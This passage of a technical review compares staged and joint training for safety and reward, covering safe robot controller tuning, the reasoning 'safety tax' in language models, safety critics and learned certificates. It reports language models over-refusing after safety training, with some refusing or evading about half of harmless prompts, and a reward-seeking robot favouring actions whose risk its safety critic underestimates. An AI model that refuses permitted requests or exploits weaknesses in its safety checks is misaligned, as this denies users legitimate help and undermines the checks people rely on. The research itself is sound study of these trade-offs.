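The other 5 is the difference between 4 and 9, the best settings in the two safe regions. A correct Lipschitz rule can't certify 7 from a reading at 4 or below, because any reading good enough to certify 7 would also certify 5, which is unsafe. SafeOpt loses the same 5, as would any interleaved method that never risks a violation, so this loss comes from the ban on violations rather than from staging. A robot in a simulator could try 5 and 6 without doing damage, find that 7 is safe, and end up at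 9. A better seed would also help, since the staged method would lose only the margin if it started from 8.

A developer can also lose reward by fixing the threshold before seeing any rewards. Suppose safety near the upper edge is $4-x$ and the true threshold is 0, but a cautious developer requires at least 1. Certification now stops at 2.8, which loses another 1 in reward. If the reward had been flat from 2.8 upward, the same caution would have lost nothing, but the developer can't know this from a stage that ignores reward. Joint training under the same strict limit would lose just as much, but once training settles, its Lagrange multiplier would tell the developer how much extra reward is available from loosening the limit by one unit. For the warehouse robot, that was 2 points per extra bump.

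None of these losses makes the machine less capable. A rover that has surveyed slopes can still drill as well as before. But a language model uses the same weights to refuse harmful requests and to solve math problems, so training it to refuse can make it worse at math.

### Reaching a separate safe region

A robot can sometimes reach the second region without breaking the ban, because a trial takes time and a computer can interrupt it. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, use this to tune robot controllers:

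1. Explore the region around the seed, as SafeOpt does. Record the states that the robot passes through in each trial, along with the controller that kept it safe from there. These controllers become backups.
2. Try a controller from outside the certified region, and monitor the robot's state throughout.
3. If the robot is about to go where no backup could protect it, switch to a backup.
4. If the trial finishes without a backup, use the new controller as the seed of a new region and return to step 1. If no new region turns up, stop and return the best certified controller.

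If the dial sets the stiffness of a robot arm, a trial at 5 would end with a backup taking over. A trial at 8 could finish if the arm stayed close enough to states it had visited before. The method would then expand the region around 8 and recover the missing 5 units of reward.

In exchange, it needs more assumptions than SafeOpt. The computer must measure the robot's state at short intervals, and the engineer must know how far the robot can move between measurements. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that this distance can be hard to estimate. The safety limit must also apply to the worst moment of a trial, such as the closest approach to an obstacle, not to a running total. With a limit of 10 bumps per trip, for example, a new controller could cause 6 bumps and its backup another 6, for a total of 12, even though each would have stayed within the limit alone. The interruption must also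 come in time to prevent harm, so the method wouldn't suit a spinal stimulation pattern that hurts immediately.

An earlier version, GoSafe, had to explore a grid of possible states, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions, but GoSafeOpt avoids the grid. Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints, where separate safe regions occurred, and it found considerably better controllers than SafeOpt. GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages, so staging doesn't prevent a method from reaching a separate safe region.

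### The safety tax

For language models, most research on lost reward concerns damage to reasoning. If $J_r(\theta)$ is a model's average score on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards, the safety tax is

$$\max\big(0,\ J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big).$$

This definition comes from *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), but the best-known measurements are older. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason at length before answering. Their main model, s1.1-32B, came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that could follow instructions but had no special reasoning training.

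They compared two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question comes with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. In SafeChain, each response follows a long line of thought. They trained the model on each dataset for five passes, updating all its weights. They tested it on competition math (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and used another model to count harmful answers to 1,000 prompts.

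| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the average benchmark score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as it had before reasoning training. SafeChain's 10-point drop on AIME amounts to three problems, since the test has only 30, but scores on the other two benchmarks also fell.

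Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model also lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. SafeChain's results varied more. LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer, while a model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model lost only 1 point. SafeChain's examples also came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data may do less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself.

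They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when reasoning and safety training happen in sequence. But they tested only one order, reasoning first, and updated all the weights in every run. The loss could come from the order, the data or the size of the update. Later experiments suggest it comes mainly from the data and the size of the update.

### Restricting the update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the order and the DirectRefusal data but changed the update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

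$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $r$, the rank, is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers independently. LoRA with a rank of 1 learns only 8,000, and every row of the change it makes to the matrix is a multiple of the same row.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested three distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops on some tests and gains on others. A LoRA rank of 1 was enough. Full fine-tuning of the largest model spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers, apparently far more than refusal requires.

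To explain this, they analyze a simplified model in which the old skill and the new safety behavior are linear regression tasks. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but forgets the old one. If the new task needs a rank of $r_s$ and LoRA has a rank of $r\ge r_s$, the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r-r_s}{D},$$

where $D$ measures how many directions the old skill is spread over and $C$ is a loss that full fine-tuning at least matches. Suppose safety needs a rank of 1 and the developer chooses 4. If $D$ is 118.5, one of the values in their simulations, the bound is 2.5% of $C$. If $D$ is 15.5, it is 19%, and if $D$ is 1.2, it exceeds 100% and promises nothing. LoRA should therefore work best when safety is a simple change and the skill to preserve is complex.

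The theory assumes that the two tasks depend on separate features of the input, which is doubtful for a model that must answer one chemistry question and refuse another. The theory's prediction held in one test, where LoRA failed to give a good trade-off on a model with no special reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest this is because following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning, but the model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, so its size may have contributed.

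LoRA limits how many directions an update can take without checking whether other skills depend on them. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do check. They run 1,000 examples of math, code and common-sense questions through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer, which form the columns of a matrix $K$. If a change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

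$$(W+\Delta)K=WK,$$

so the layer gives the same outputs on those examples as before. Changes of this kind make up the null space of $K$. In a layer with two inputs, if general tasks only ever use the first, safety training can freely change the weight on the second. An update of $(3,2)$ to the two weights would become $(0,2)$.

In practice almost every direction gets some use, so the method, called NSPO, treats directions with very little use as free and projects every safety update onto them.

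Niu and colleagues trained two instruction-following models this way, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model. The Qwen model's harmful responses fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, while its accuracy on the MATH benchmark stayed at about 75%. Losses on other general benchmarks were mostly below one point, but the Llama model lost nearly three points on a test of instruction following.

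Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favors responses scoring above the average for their prompt. Without a reference-model penalty, GRPO made the models safer but damaged their general skills. Adding the penalty protected those skills but made the models less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and general skills, which suggests that an update's direction matters more than its size. They report that NSPO even moved the weights further than GRPO did, but their evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that doesn't reliably preserve distances.

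The null space doesn't completely remove the trade-off. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their skills but became less safe, because more examples leave fewer free directions. Skills that the examples don't cover aren't protected.

### Safety data in the model's own words

Developers often get safety examples from a stronger "teacher" model, so the student learns the teacher's style and way of thinking along with its refusals. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the student write its own examples instead. They put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest without the instruction. The student answers harmless prompts normally, and the same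 classifier filters those responses.

The reference-model penalty from RLHF helps explain why this might work. Let $a$ be the share of the model's own responses to a prompt that pass the filter, and let $p^+$ be the distribution of those responses. For any other distribution $q$ of passing responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\log a+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^+).$$

The first term is the change needed to pass the filter, which is about 1.6 if only 20% of responses pass. The second is the additional change from learning responses from another source, and it is zero only when the model learns from its own responses.

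The instruction distorts the model's responses a little, but without it the model rarely produces refusals it can learn from. Lee and colleagues tried a version without the instruction, keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing this test, so the data consist mostly of prompts the model already handles well. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version made the model slightly less safe, while the version with the instruction made it much safer.

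On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, THINKSAFE reduced harmful responses on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6% and raised average reasoning accuracy from 74.5% to 77.2%. An experiment that swapped data between two models of similar size is the most useful for explaining why safety training can lower reasoning accuracy. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell by 0.5 points when it learned from its own examples, but by 22.6 points when it learned from a DeepSeek model's examples. Both runs used the same order of training and the same type of update, LoRA with a rank of 32, so LoRA doesn't prevent large losses with every kind of data.

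The match between data and model can't be the whole explanation, though. Another dataset, STAR-1, was much harder for the Qwen model to predict than the model's own examples, yet training on STAR-1 didn't reduce the model's reasoning ability. Lee and colleagues don't claim that a smaller KL divergence is enough to preserve reasoning.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on either the original DirectRefusal examples or versions the model had rewritten in its own words. They used either full fine-tuning or QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen weights. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

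| Type of update | Original data: reasoning | Safe responses | Rewritten data: reasoning | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18.5% | 99.5% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| QLoRA | 58.0% | 38.3% | 59.2% | 98.7% |

With full fine-tuning, rewriting the data recovered about 30 of the 39 points lost. Switching to QLoRA on the rewritten data recovered the rest. The data and the type of update both seem to matter, although the QLoRA runs also used a lower learning rate and more passes through the data.

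QLoRA with the original data scored high on reasoning, but its results on the three main safety tests exactly match those of the model before safety training. It therefore avoided the safety tax by learning almost nothing about safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got LoRA to work with the same dataset on other models, so the training settings may be the problem.

Besides changing the style, rewriting makes the examples less repetitive. DirectRefusal uses the same short line of thought in every example, which could teach a model to stop thinking. Lee and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they removed the reasoning from a DeepSeek model's refusals. The model's average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, even though it had generated the refusals itself.

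Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning got worse as they added more of the original examples, yet ten were enough to raise the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. Those ten also made the model refuse or evade nearly half of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure this kind of lost reward. Even with LoRA, a DeepSeek model trained on DirectRefusal refused half of the harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests.

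### Testing the order

All these methods keep safety training last but reduce the loss in reasoning ability, so a separate safety stage doesn't have to weaken reasoning much. It's harder to tell whether joint training would weaken it even less.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, retrained s1.1-7B from its original Qwen model with STAR-1 safety examples mixed into its 1,000 reasoning examples. Fifty safety examples were enough to restore refusals, with no loss on GPQA or MATH-500. Xie and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model on STAR-1 after its reasoning training, updating all its weights. Its score fell from 39.9% to 31.3% on GPQA and from 81.4% to 54.3% on MATH-500.

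This comparison favors joint training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training order. Xie and colleagues used 1,000 safety examples instead of 50, and they allowed the model less reasoning during testing. Yong and Bach also cite earlier work in which STAR-1 preserved the reasoning of distilled DeepSeek models even though safety training came second.

Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test with reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that could already reason. One version trained only on safety, as a separate stage would. Another mixed in reasoning problems. A third also removed conflicts between the two goals. If $g_r$ is the update that would improve reasoning and $g_s$ the update that would improve safety, the two conflict when their inner product is negative. The method then replaces $g_s$ with

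$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-1,2)$, the corrected safety update is $(0,2)$, which no longer conflicts with reasoning. NSPO computes the directions to protect before training, whereas this method checks for conflicts at every step.

| Training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.8% | 39.8% |
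| Safety only | 90.6% | 30.1% |
| Safety and reasoning mixed | 90.6% | 32.5% |
| Mixed, with conflicts removed | 93.1% | 33.7% |

Mixing in reasoning problems made no difference on MATH-500 and recovered only about a quarter of the loss on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Removing conflicts helped more on math, but the 2.5-point gap is only about a dozen problems. Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated. That matches the average across their five benchmarks, which fell by less than one point, but the coding score remained six points below the original. Their guarantee also assumes very small training steps, and the method can only detect conflicts with the reasoning problems in its training data.

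Timing can also affect how well a model resists attacks. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning did not improve a Qwen model's resistance, but training on the same data earlier improved it greatly.

Joint training can also weaken a skill that the developer wants to keep if the reward leaves that skill out. When Niu and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to their Qwen model, the model's accuracy on MATH fell from 74.8% to 44.6%, and it gave more harmful responses on HarmBench than before. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so better settings might have helped. But Safe RLHF's objective doesn't directly require the model to keep getting math problems right.

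## Learned safety checks once reward optimization begins

A language model's skills and safety depend on the same weights, but a robot can use one neural network to predict danger and another to choose actions. Optimizing the second network for reward then can't overwrite what the first has learned, so the safety limit remains an enforced constraint. However, the limit is only as reliable as the first network's predictions, which lack even the guarantees of StageOpt's Gaussian-process certificates, whose proofs hold only under certain assumptions.

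### The safety critic

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that predicts what will follow from an action. Most critics predict reward, but a safety critic predicts the chance of failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one before the robot's real task, in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. They only have to label the failures themselves, such as falls, and the critic learns which earlier actions lead to them. Its estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$ should satisfy

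$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 if the robot has already failed and 0 otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor.

At each step, the robot samples several actions from its policy, discards those the critic scores above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest score. The default discount is 0.7 and the default threshold is 0.1. An action that makes a fall certain six steps later therefore scores 0.12 and the check blocks it, but one that makes a fall certain seven steps later scores 0.08 and passes. This is safe only if the robot can still avoid the fall once it is six steps away.

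The critic's estimates also depend on which policy generates its training data. If that policy is reckless, even a careful step can look dangerous because of what the policy does next. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore let the critic block actions while it is still learning, and they favor actions just below the threshold, which help show where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

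The robot then learns a new task for reward. The critic restricts its actions, and a Lagrange multiplier penalizes its policy for proposing risky ones. The published procedure for this stage updates the policy and the multipliers but not the critic, although the paper elsewhere describes a safety layer that adapts alongside the policy.

In one simulated experiment, a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second and then had to speed up to 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, roughly a third as often as without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava only 1% of the time. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but an unrestricted learner became better at the task.

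Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the robot tries in the new task stays below the risk threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that its training data cover every state and action the robot will meet later. They don't rely on these assumptions in their experiments, and they leave unfamiliar situations to future work.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, add a second policy whose only job is to get the robot out of danger. They first train the critic and this recovery policy on recorded violations. For a task in which a robot must lift a red block without toppling its neighbors, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, of which 363 were violations. The robot then learns the task as follows:

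1. The task policy, which optimizes only reward, proposes an action.
2. If the critic's estimate is below the threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses another.
3. The task policy learns from the outcome as if its own proposal had caused it.
4. The critic and the recovery policy also update on the new experience.

Without step 3, the task policy would never learn to connect the dangerous actions it proposes with the recoveries that follow, so it would keep proposing those actions. The robot rarely completed the block task when this step was left out.

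Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by successes per violation. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method on six simulated tasks, and three times better on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The other methods included Srinivasan and colleagues' method and several others that train one policy for both reward and safety. Every method with a safety critic had the same recordings to learn from, so the advantage came from how Recovery RL used its critic. This is good evidence for giving reward and safety separate policies, but it doesn't show which one the robot should learn first.

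Another test on the block task bears more directly on the question of order. Performance was much worse when the critic and recovery policy had no training before the task, but freezing them after that training hurt it much less. The recordings came from a robot reaching for the same red block, so the task policy probably had few chances to lead the robot anywhere unfamiliar.

On the block task, the recovery policy was already in control for more than 95% of the remaining violations, so the critic had flagged the danger, but perhaps too late. On the surgical robot, which relied on camera images, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, because the critic had not flagged the danger.

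### How a check goes stale

A critic that stays the same can become less accurate when the policy changes which states the robot visits. This is one form of constraint drift. Suppose the critic is wrong only on icy floors, where a cautious robot spends 1% of its time. If a faster policy takes shortcuts that put the robot on ice 20% of the time, the critic's error rate rises from 1% to 20%.

Training the critic on very safe behavior can make the problem worse. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. A policy trained only for safety may never grasp the bag, so its critic gets little data on what happens when a robot drags the bag along a table. The critic will still have to evaluate such actions once the robot has a task.

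Reward optimization also favors actions whose danger the critic underestimates, even in familiar states. Suppose a warehouse robot can choose among 20 fast routes, each with a 20% risk of an accident, and one slow route with a 2% risk. The limit is 10%. For each fast route, the critic independently gives one of three estimates:

| Estimated risk | Probability of this estimate | Passes the check? |
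|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.1 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.8 | No |
| 32% | 0.1 | No |

The critic's estimates are correct on average. A robot that considers one fast route at random, and takes the slow route if the check blocks it, has an accident on 3.8% of trips. A reward-seeking robot looks for any fast route that passes and has an 88% chance of finding one, so its accident risk is about 18%, while the critic predicts 7%. Both robots have the same critic and routes, and differ only in whether they search for reward.

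Further training can correct the critic, but the robot may have to crash to provide the data. If the critic estimates a route's crash risk at 8% when the true risk is 20%, fifty trips would cause about ten crashes instead of the expected four.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe a closely related bias in how critics learn. When an algorithm looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost, it tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. If $\epsilon_a$ is a random error with an average of zero, then

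$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q(a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big]\ \le\ \min_a Q(a).$$

Compared with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy, the critics' predictions were consistently too low in both CPO and Stooke and colleagues' controller-style Lagrangian method. Both are joint methods that keep updating their critics, so joint training doesn't remove this bias.

### Making the critic more cautious

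One remedy is to train several critics and use one of the higher risk estimates. Recovery RL uses the higher of two. If the warehouse robot had two critics with independent errors, the chance that at least one fast route passed both would be 18%, and the accident risk would fall to about 5%. The real benefit would be smaller because critics that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

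*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also uses a high estimate from a group of critics, and explains why safety critics need more care than reward critics. A reward critic can be wrong about the amount of reward as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but a safety critic also has to get the amount right because the check compares it with a fixed limit. However, a high estimate rules out some safe policies. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a term to keep its critic from overestimating risk.

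Gao and colleagues' method stores recent unsafe states and adds a cost to any state that resembles them, so it raises the critic's cost estimates only where there is reason to. It reduced violations on eight simulated tasks while earning about as much reward as competing methods. When they replaced the memory with a constant extra cost, a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising the estimates uniformly does not reliably reduce violations.

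*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) warns that a critic trained to overestimate cost can still misjudge some highly rewarding actions that are unsafe or unfamiliar. Its method therefore also lowers the predicted reward of such actions.

Even accurate predictions might not be enough to keep a policy safe. An experiment in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) started with policies that had learned only from safe recordings, then gave more weight to actions with high estimated value. The policies then exceeded their safety limits on five of the seven tasks where they had previously met them. On the navigation tasks that failed, replacing the learned values with ideal ones still left the policies well over the limit, so errors in the learned values can't explain all of the failures.

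### Learning the certificate and the policy together

Instead of fixing a check in advance, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, adjust it as the robot learns. Their certificate is an "energy" function $\phi$, which should be zero or below in safe states and positive in dangerous ones. Every action must satisfy

$$\phi(s')<\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\},$$

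so a safe state must lead to another safe state, and a robot in danger must reduce its energy by more than $\eta$ or return to safety.

The certificate is valid only if the robot always has an action that satisfies this rule. For avoiding obstacles, Ma and colleagues use

$$\phi=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the minimum safe distance, and $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance is changing. Training adjusts $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$. Take $\sigma=0$, $n=1$, $k=0.5$ and a minimum distance of 1 meter. A robot standing 3 meters away has an energy of −2, but one approaching at 6 meters per second from the same spot has an energy of +1 and must slow down. If its brakes are weak, $k$ has to be larger so that it starts braking sooner.

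Researchers train the policy and the certificate together because each depends on the other. They need a certificate to train a safe policy, and a policy to find out whether the robot can satisfy the certificate. Ma and colleagues update the policy fastest, a network of Lagrange multipliers more slowly, and the certificate slowest. They adjust the certificate to reduce the violations of the energy rule that remain under the current policy.

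They tested this on six Safety Gym environments. Theirs was the only method in the main comparison whose finished policies had no violations. CPO and the Lagrangian methods still had some, even with a cost limit of zero. The jointly trained robots did about as well as the others at pushing objects but earned less reward when navigating to goals.

Ma and colleagues also trained policies with fixed certificates. A handwritten certificate failed in some environments, but one that earlier researchers had verified kept violations of the energy rule near zero, much like the jointly learned certificate. Joint synthesis therefore seems most useful when nobody already has a valid certificate.

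Its main weakness is that the robot acts while the certificate is still being learned. A policy can satisfy the current energy rule and still crash because the rule is wrong, and the certificate changes more slowly than any other part. As with other Lagrangian methods, the convergence proof covers only the point that training converges to, in this case a local optimum.

Joint synthesis can also make a certificate too cautious, because Ma and colleagues' objective doesn't penalize marking safe states as dangerous. *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty for unnecessarily high energy. In a simulation of two aircraft avoiding each other, the penalty shrank the region marked unsafe, which still covered the truly unsafe states. However, the convergence proof no longer applies with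 the penalty.

### Freezing or updating the check

Recent work hasn't settled whether to keep training a safety check once the robot starts optimizing for reward. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) freeze the check. Before the task, they train a recovery policy and a world model, which predicts how the robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. They collect relevant failures in simulation by adding noise to the robot's starting policy.

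Freezing a world model is less risky than freezing an ordinary safety critic. The critic's estimates are for a robot that keeps behaving as it did during the critic's training. Li and colleagues' model simulates the next few steps using the current task policy, so its predictions change as the policy does. Those predictions can still be wrong in situations the recorded data don't cover.

On a real robot arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% compared with the same learning algorithm without a safety check. In simulation it reduced them by 43.6%, and the world model did better than a Recovery RL critic on all four tasks:

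| Simulated task | Failed episodes with world model | With Recovery RL's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Push an object within bounds | 951 | 1,251 |
| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

These are averages over a million training steps, so even the better check let through hundreds or thousands of failures. Li and colleagues say they froze the recovery policy because failure data were scarce, and that freezing it made exploration safer, but neither of their ablation experiments tests that choice. In their theoretical argument, they also assume that safe actions earn more reward than risky ones on average, which leaves out cases where reward and safety conflict.

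*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating its safety filter after reward optimization begins. The filter changes a proposed action as little as possible to make it safe, or looks for the least harmful action if no safe one exists. It stays fixed during each update of the task policy, then continues learning from a large store of past experience. The store keeps old unsafe moments, so the critic still trains on dangers that the policy has learned to avoid. The task policy optimizes only reward, but it trains with the filter in place, so it can adapt to the filter's corrections.

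A simulated humanoid trained this way to walk while avoiding a protected area had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. Zhang and colleagues note that the learned filter is not a formal certificate. Their result shows that reward and safety can have separate objectives even when both are learned at the same time.

A robot can sometimes update its safety check without having an accident. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that compares a world model's predictions with what happens next and adjusts the safety check when they disagree, so the robot can learn from a near miss or from an object that slides farther than expected. In tests on a simulated robot arm, the method had the fewest failures under normal conditions and about the same success rate as its competitors.

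Reward critics also become inaccurate when a robot moves from recorded data to live training. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists several remedies, including a warm-up period on new data and a second critic trained partly on live experience. The paper's own method leaves the critic out of pretraining. That is reasonable for a reward critic, whose errors mostly waste time, but a robot that starts without a safety critic has nothing to block dangerous actions while it trains one.

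## When the order should not matter in theory

Wachi and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a language model for safety and then reward, for reward and then safety, or for both at once produces the same model. This holds even though the second stage changes the same response probabilities as the first and might be expected to override it. Their stepwise method, SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization), relies on this result.

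### Why the stages can swap places

SACPO starts from nearly the same problem as Safe RLHF, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)\big]\ge b.$$

Here $g$ is a safety score, higher for safer replies, and $b$ is the lowest acceptable average. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the problem becomes ordinary training on the combined score $r+\lambda g$. The exact solution behind DPO then applies, with the combined score in place of the reward:

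$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r+\lambda g}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda g}{\beta}\Big).$$

Reward training alone would multiply the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. A later safety stage can then multiply them by $\exp(\lambda g/\beta)$ if it uses the reward-trained model as its reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as its penalty weight. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so safety can also come first. Each additional safety limit, such as one on biased answers, multiplies the probabilities by its own factor.

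Suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address. The model can give the address, offer to help pass on a message, or refuse.

| | Address | Message | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward $r$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety $g$ | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Let $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both be 1. For joint training, the combined scores are 0, 1 and 0, so the message's probability grows by a factor of $e\approx2.72$ and the others stay as they are. This gives 0.5, 0.815 and 0.2, and dividing by their total makes them add up to 1. The staged schedules reach the same place by different routes:

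| Training | Address | Message | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Safety, then reward | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Reward only | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Reward, then safety | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Both at once | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the safety it learns first. After the safety stage, the model gives out the address 12% of the time, and the reward stage raises this to 33%. Joint training would also have ended at 33%, because a multiplier of 1 allows that much harm in exchange for the reward. To keep the rate at 10%, the developer would need a multiplier of about 1.74, whatever the order.

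Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove a more general version. It covers any number of preference datasets and any loss that, like DPO's, depends only on how training changes the gap between two responses' log-probabilities. Each dataset then shifts that gap by a fixed amount, regardless of which model the training stage starts from, and the total change is the sum of these shifts. The proof assumes that each dataset has a single best shift, but with DPO there may not be one. If every comparison favors the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum.

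They also tested how well order independence holds in real training. They split the public preference dataset UltraFeedback into nine sources and trained four language models on three, six or nine of them, in three different orders each time. They used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss does have a minimum. Changing the order shifted the log-probability gaps at most twice as much as changing only the random seed. This is encouraging, but the nine sources weren't chosen to conflict with one another, the way safety and reward do in the address example.

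### When the penalties don't match

The two stages often use different penalty weights in practice, and this can undo most of the safety training. Suppose the safety stage trains on $\lambda g$ with a weight of $\beta_s$ and the reward stage trains on $r$ with a weight of $\beta_r$. Together they multiply the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of

$$\frac{r}{\beta_r}+\frac{\lambda g}{\beta_s}=\frac{1}{\beta_r}\Big(r+\lambda\,\frac{\beta_r}{\beta_s}\,g\Big).$$

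This is the joint-training solution at $\beta_r$, with a multiplier of $\lambda\beta_r/\beta_s$ instead of $\lambda$. If the reward stage uses a weaker penalty than the safety stage, the effective weight on safety falls below $\lambda$.

Suppose the safety stage in the address example keeps a penalty weight of 1, but the reward stage uses 0.25. The reward stage then multiplies the address's probability by $e^{8}$, or about 2,981, and the message's by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The model gives out the address 92% of the time. Joint training at 0.25 would give it out 3% of the time, because the message still has the higher combined score and the weaker penalty lets the model follow that score more closely.

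The order doesn't cause the problem, since reward training at 0.25 followed by safety training at 1 also ends at 92%. Running both stages at 0.25 would fix it in either order. But a developer who trains for safety first has to know how strong a penalty the reward stage will use, and that may not be decided yet. If someone else fine-tunes the model later, the developer may never learn what penalty they used.

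### Replies with zero probability

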